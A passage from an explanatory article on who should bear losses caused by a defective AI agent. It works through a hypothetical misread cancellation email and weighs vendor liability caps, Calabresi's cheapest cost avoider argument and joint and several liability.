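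The cap can also hurt the hotel, which never agreed to it. Suppose the shop is bankrupt and has only $30,000 left. Even with $20,000 from the vendor, the hotel could recover at most $50,000, and less if other creditors had claims.

The result would be different if the $100,000 were compensation for a guest's burns and the new EU directive applied. If a defect in the agent had caused the injury, the guest could claim the full amount from the vendor as the manufacturer. The cap would limit only what the vendor owed the shop.

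### Who can prevent harm most cheaply

A long-standing argument in the economics of law is that the loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider". If that party has to pay for accidents, it will take any precaution that costs less than the accidents would.

Suppose each shop that uses the agent has a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000 this way, an average loss of $1,000 a year. The vendor could fix the misreading for $300 a year per shop. A shop could prevent the same loss by paying someone $700 a year to approve cancellations. Either precaution costs less than the average loss, but the vendor's costs less than half as much as the shop's. A vendor that had to bear the full loss would spend the $300.

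With the cap, the vendor expects to pay at most $200 a year per shop, so it saves money by leaving the fault alone. The shop expects to lose the other $800, so it spends $700 on an approver. The cap therefore leads the shop to put a human in the loop, which costs more than twice as much as repairing the software.

The shop could offer to pay the vendor for the repair, which would leave both better off. But the shop would first have to know about the fault, and one small customer may have little influence over what a large vendor repairs.

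The main objection to Calabresi's approach is that often no single company can prevent the harm most cheaply. Only the vendor can change how the agent interprets email, but only the shop knows that a hotel is about to open and can require a phone call before anyone cancels its order. Making either company always pay would give the other less reason to take its own precautions. Courts would also have to estimate what each precaution would have cost, using figures from companies that gain by exaggerating them.

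Joint and several liability would reduce these problems, because the victim could recover the whole loss before the companies divided it according to what each could have prevented. For hiring software, Chang similarly favours making the vendor liable when it effectively makes the decision, and letting vendors and employers reallocate the cost through negotiated indemnities.

That works better for Workday's large corporate customers than for a shop that has to accept a vendor's standard terms. Lawmakers could protect smaller customers by restricting liability caps for losses from defects that only the vendor could have found or fixed. A cap is easier to justify when the shop could have prevented the loss itself, for example by calling the hotel.
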